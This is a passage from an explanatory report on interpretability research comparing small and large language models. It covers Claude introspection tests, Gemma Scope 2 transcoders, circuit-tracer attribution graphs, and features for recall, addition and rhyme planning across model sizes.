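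*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) tested introspection in both small and large Claude models. Jack Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, and Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials under the most favourable settings. Smaller and older models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, generally did worse. Testing only Haiku would have led researchers to underestimate this ability in Opus. Post-training also affected the results, so we can't attribute the difference to size alone. The experiment tested what the models reported and did not trace the circuits behind the reports.

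In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues described a "global workspace" in language models. Anthropic summarises it as a mental workspace that emerges in Claude and holds thoughts that don't appear in its output. Researchers comparing a small and a large model would therefore have to look for it inside each.

No published study appears to trace the same behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku and a larger Claude model. Lindsey and colleagues say it is an open question how the mechanisms they describe appear in other models and change with scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be the best first comparison because it belongs to the same generation as Haiku. A current flagship would differ in size and also by several generations of data and training.

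### Matched dictionaries for open models

Outside groups can't trace circuits in Claude, but they can compare small and large Gemma 3 models from Google. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes feature dictionaries for Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters.

Attribution graphs require *transcoders*, which are trained substitutes for MLPs, rather than sparse autoencoders. Gemma Scope 2 has transcoders for every layer of all five models. At each model size, the transcoders have about 16,000 or 256,000 features per layer and a target of 10 or 100 active features. Researchers could therefore trace the same prompt in the 1B model and the 27B flagship with the same settings. Google DeepMind (2025) calls coverage of the whole family essential for studying behaviour that emerges only at scale.

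However, equal settings don't guarantee equally complete graphs. The 1B model has 26 layers and the 27B model has 62, so at the larger setting they get about 7 million and 16 million features, respectively. The 27B model has 27 times as many parameters but gets only 2.4 times as many features. Its dictionaries may therefore miss more of what it represents, so researchers should compare reconstruction errors before comparing circuits.

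Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku with *cross-layer transcoders*, whose features also write to later layers. According to McDougall and colleagues, Gemma Scope 2 includes these only for the 270M and 1B models. A likely reason is that the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers, because each layer's features need separate output weights for every later layer. A 62-layer model has about 5.6 times as many such pairs of layers as a 26-layer model. Google's model card for the 4B dictionaries, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, does list cross-layer transcoders, but the same passage describes some of the 4B files as trained on the 270M model, so the text may have come from the smaller model's card.

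The type of transcoder affects the length of the paths in a graph. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found that the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. With separate transcoders, a graph can show the same concept passing from layer to layer through a long chain of features. On a prompt asking for Copenhagen's country, one such chain had seven steps, all through features for "Copenhagen". A cross-layer transcoder merged these features into features in the first layer.

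A comparison of Gemma 3 1B and 27B would have to use the separate kind. The 27B model's graph might then have longer chains simply because the model has more layers, even if both models followed the same algorithm. Researchers could reduce this problem by merging features that repeat the same concept before they compare the graphs.

Gemma Scope 2 also has dictionaries for the instruction-tuned version of every model, so researchers can use it to study the effects of post-training. McDougall and colleagues made these by further training the pretrained models' dictionaries on each model's own responses to users' prompts. Some configurations come in several versions with different random seeds. If changing only the seed changes a model's graph, researchers should expect at least that much difference between graphs of two model sizes.

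*Qwen-Scope* is a similar resource for Alibaba's Qwen models. Here too, sparse autoencoders for two model sizes are enough to compare features, but matched attribution graphs require transcoders for every layer of both models.

### Haiku's mechanisms in open models

The open library *circuit-tracer* computes attribution graphs for models that already have transcoders and lets researchers change features and observe the effect on the output. Anthropic reports using its open tools to study multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode have published joint replications and extensions of circuit tracing on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs.

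In Neuronpedia's example graph of the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B, the path to "Austin" again goes through features for Texas. Gemma 2 2B has no known training relation to Claude, so the resemblance probably comes from the task and from similar training text. The resemblance makes it more likely that a larger Claude model also has a Texas step, but we can't infer from it how much that model would depend on the step compared with the shortcut. Earlier studies that Lindsey and colleagues cite found two-step recall in some cases but not in all, so one successful prompt doesn't establish a general method.

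Haiku's features for addition also resemble the simple rules that Nikankin and colleagues had found in the neurons of open models, including Llama 3 8B and 70B. They fit less well with the circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark used to describe numbers, because some important features in Haiku respond to numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 95, which circles can't describe. Ameisen and colleagues still consider the two accounts largely compatible.

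Planning may depend more on size. When Lindsey and colleagues added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 poems, Haiku ended the next line with that word 70% of the time. Earlier research they cite found no evidence of planning in small models and tentative signs that larger models look further ahead. These studies used different methods and tasks, so they don't establish the size at which planning begins. Researchers could test this more directly with Gemma Scope 2 by giving the same couplets to all five Gemma 3 models, looking for features for the rhyme at the line break, and checking whether suppressing them changes the next line.
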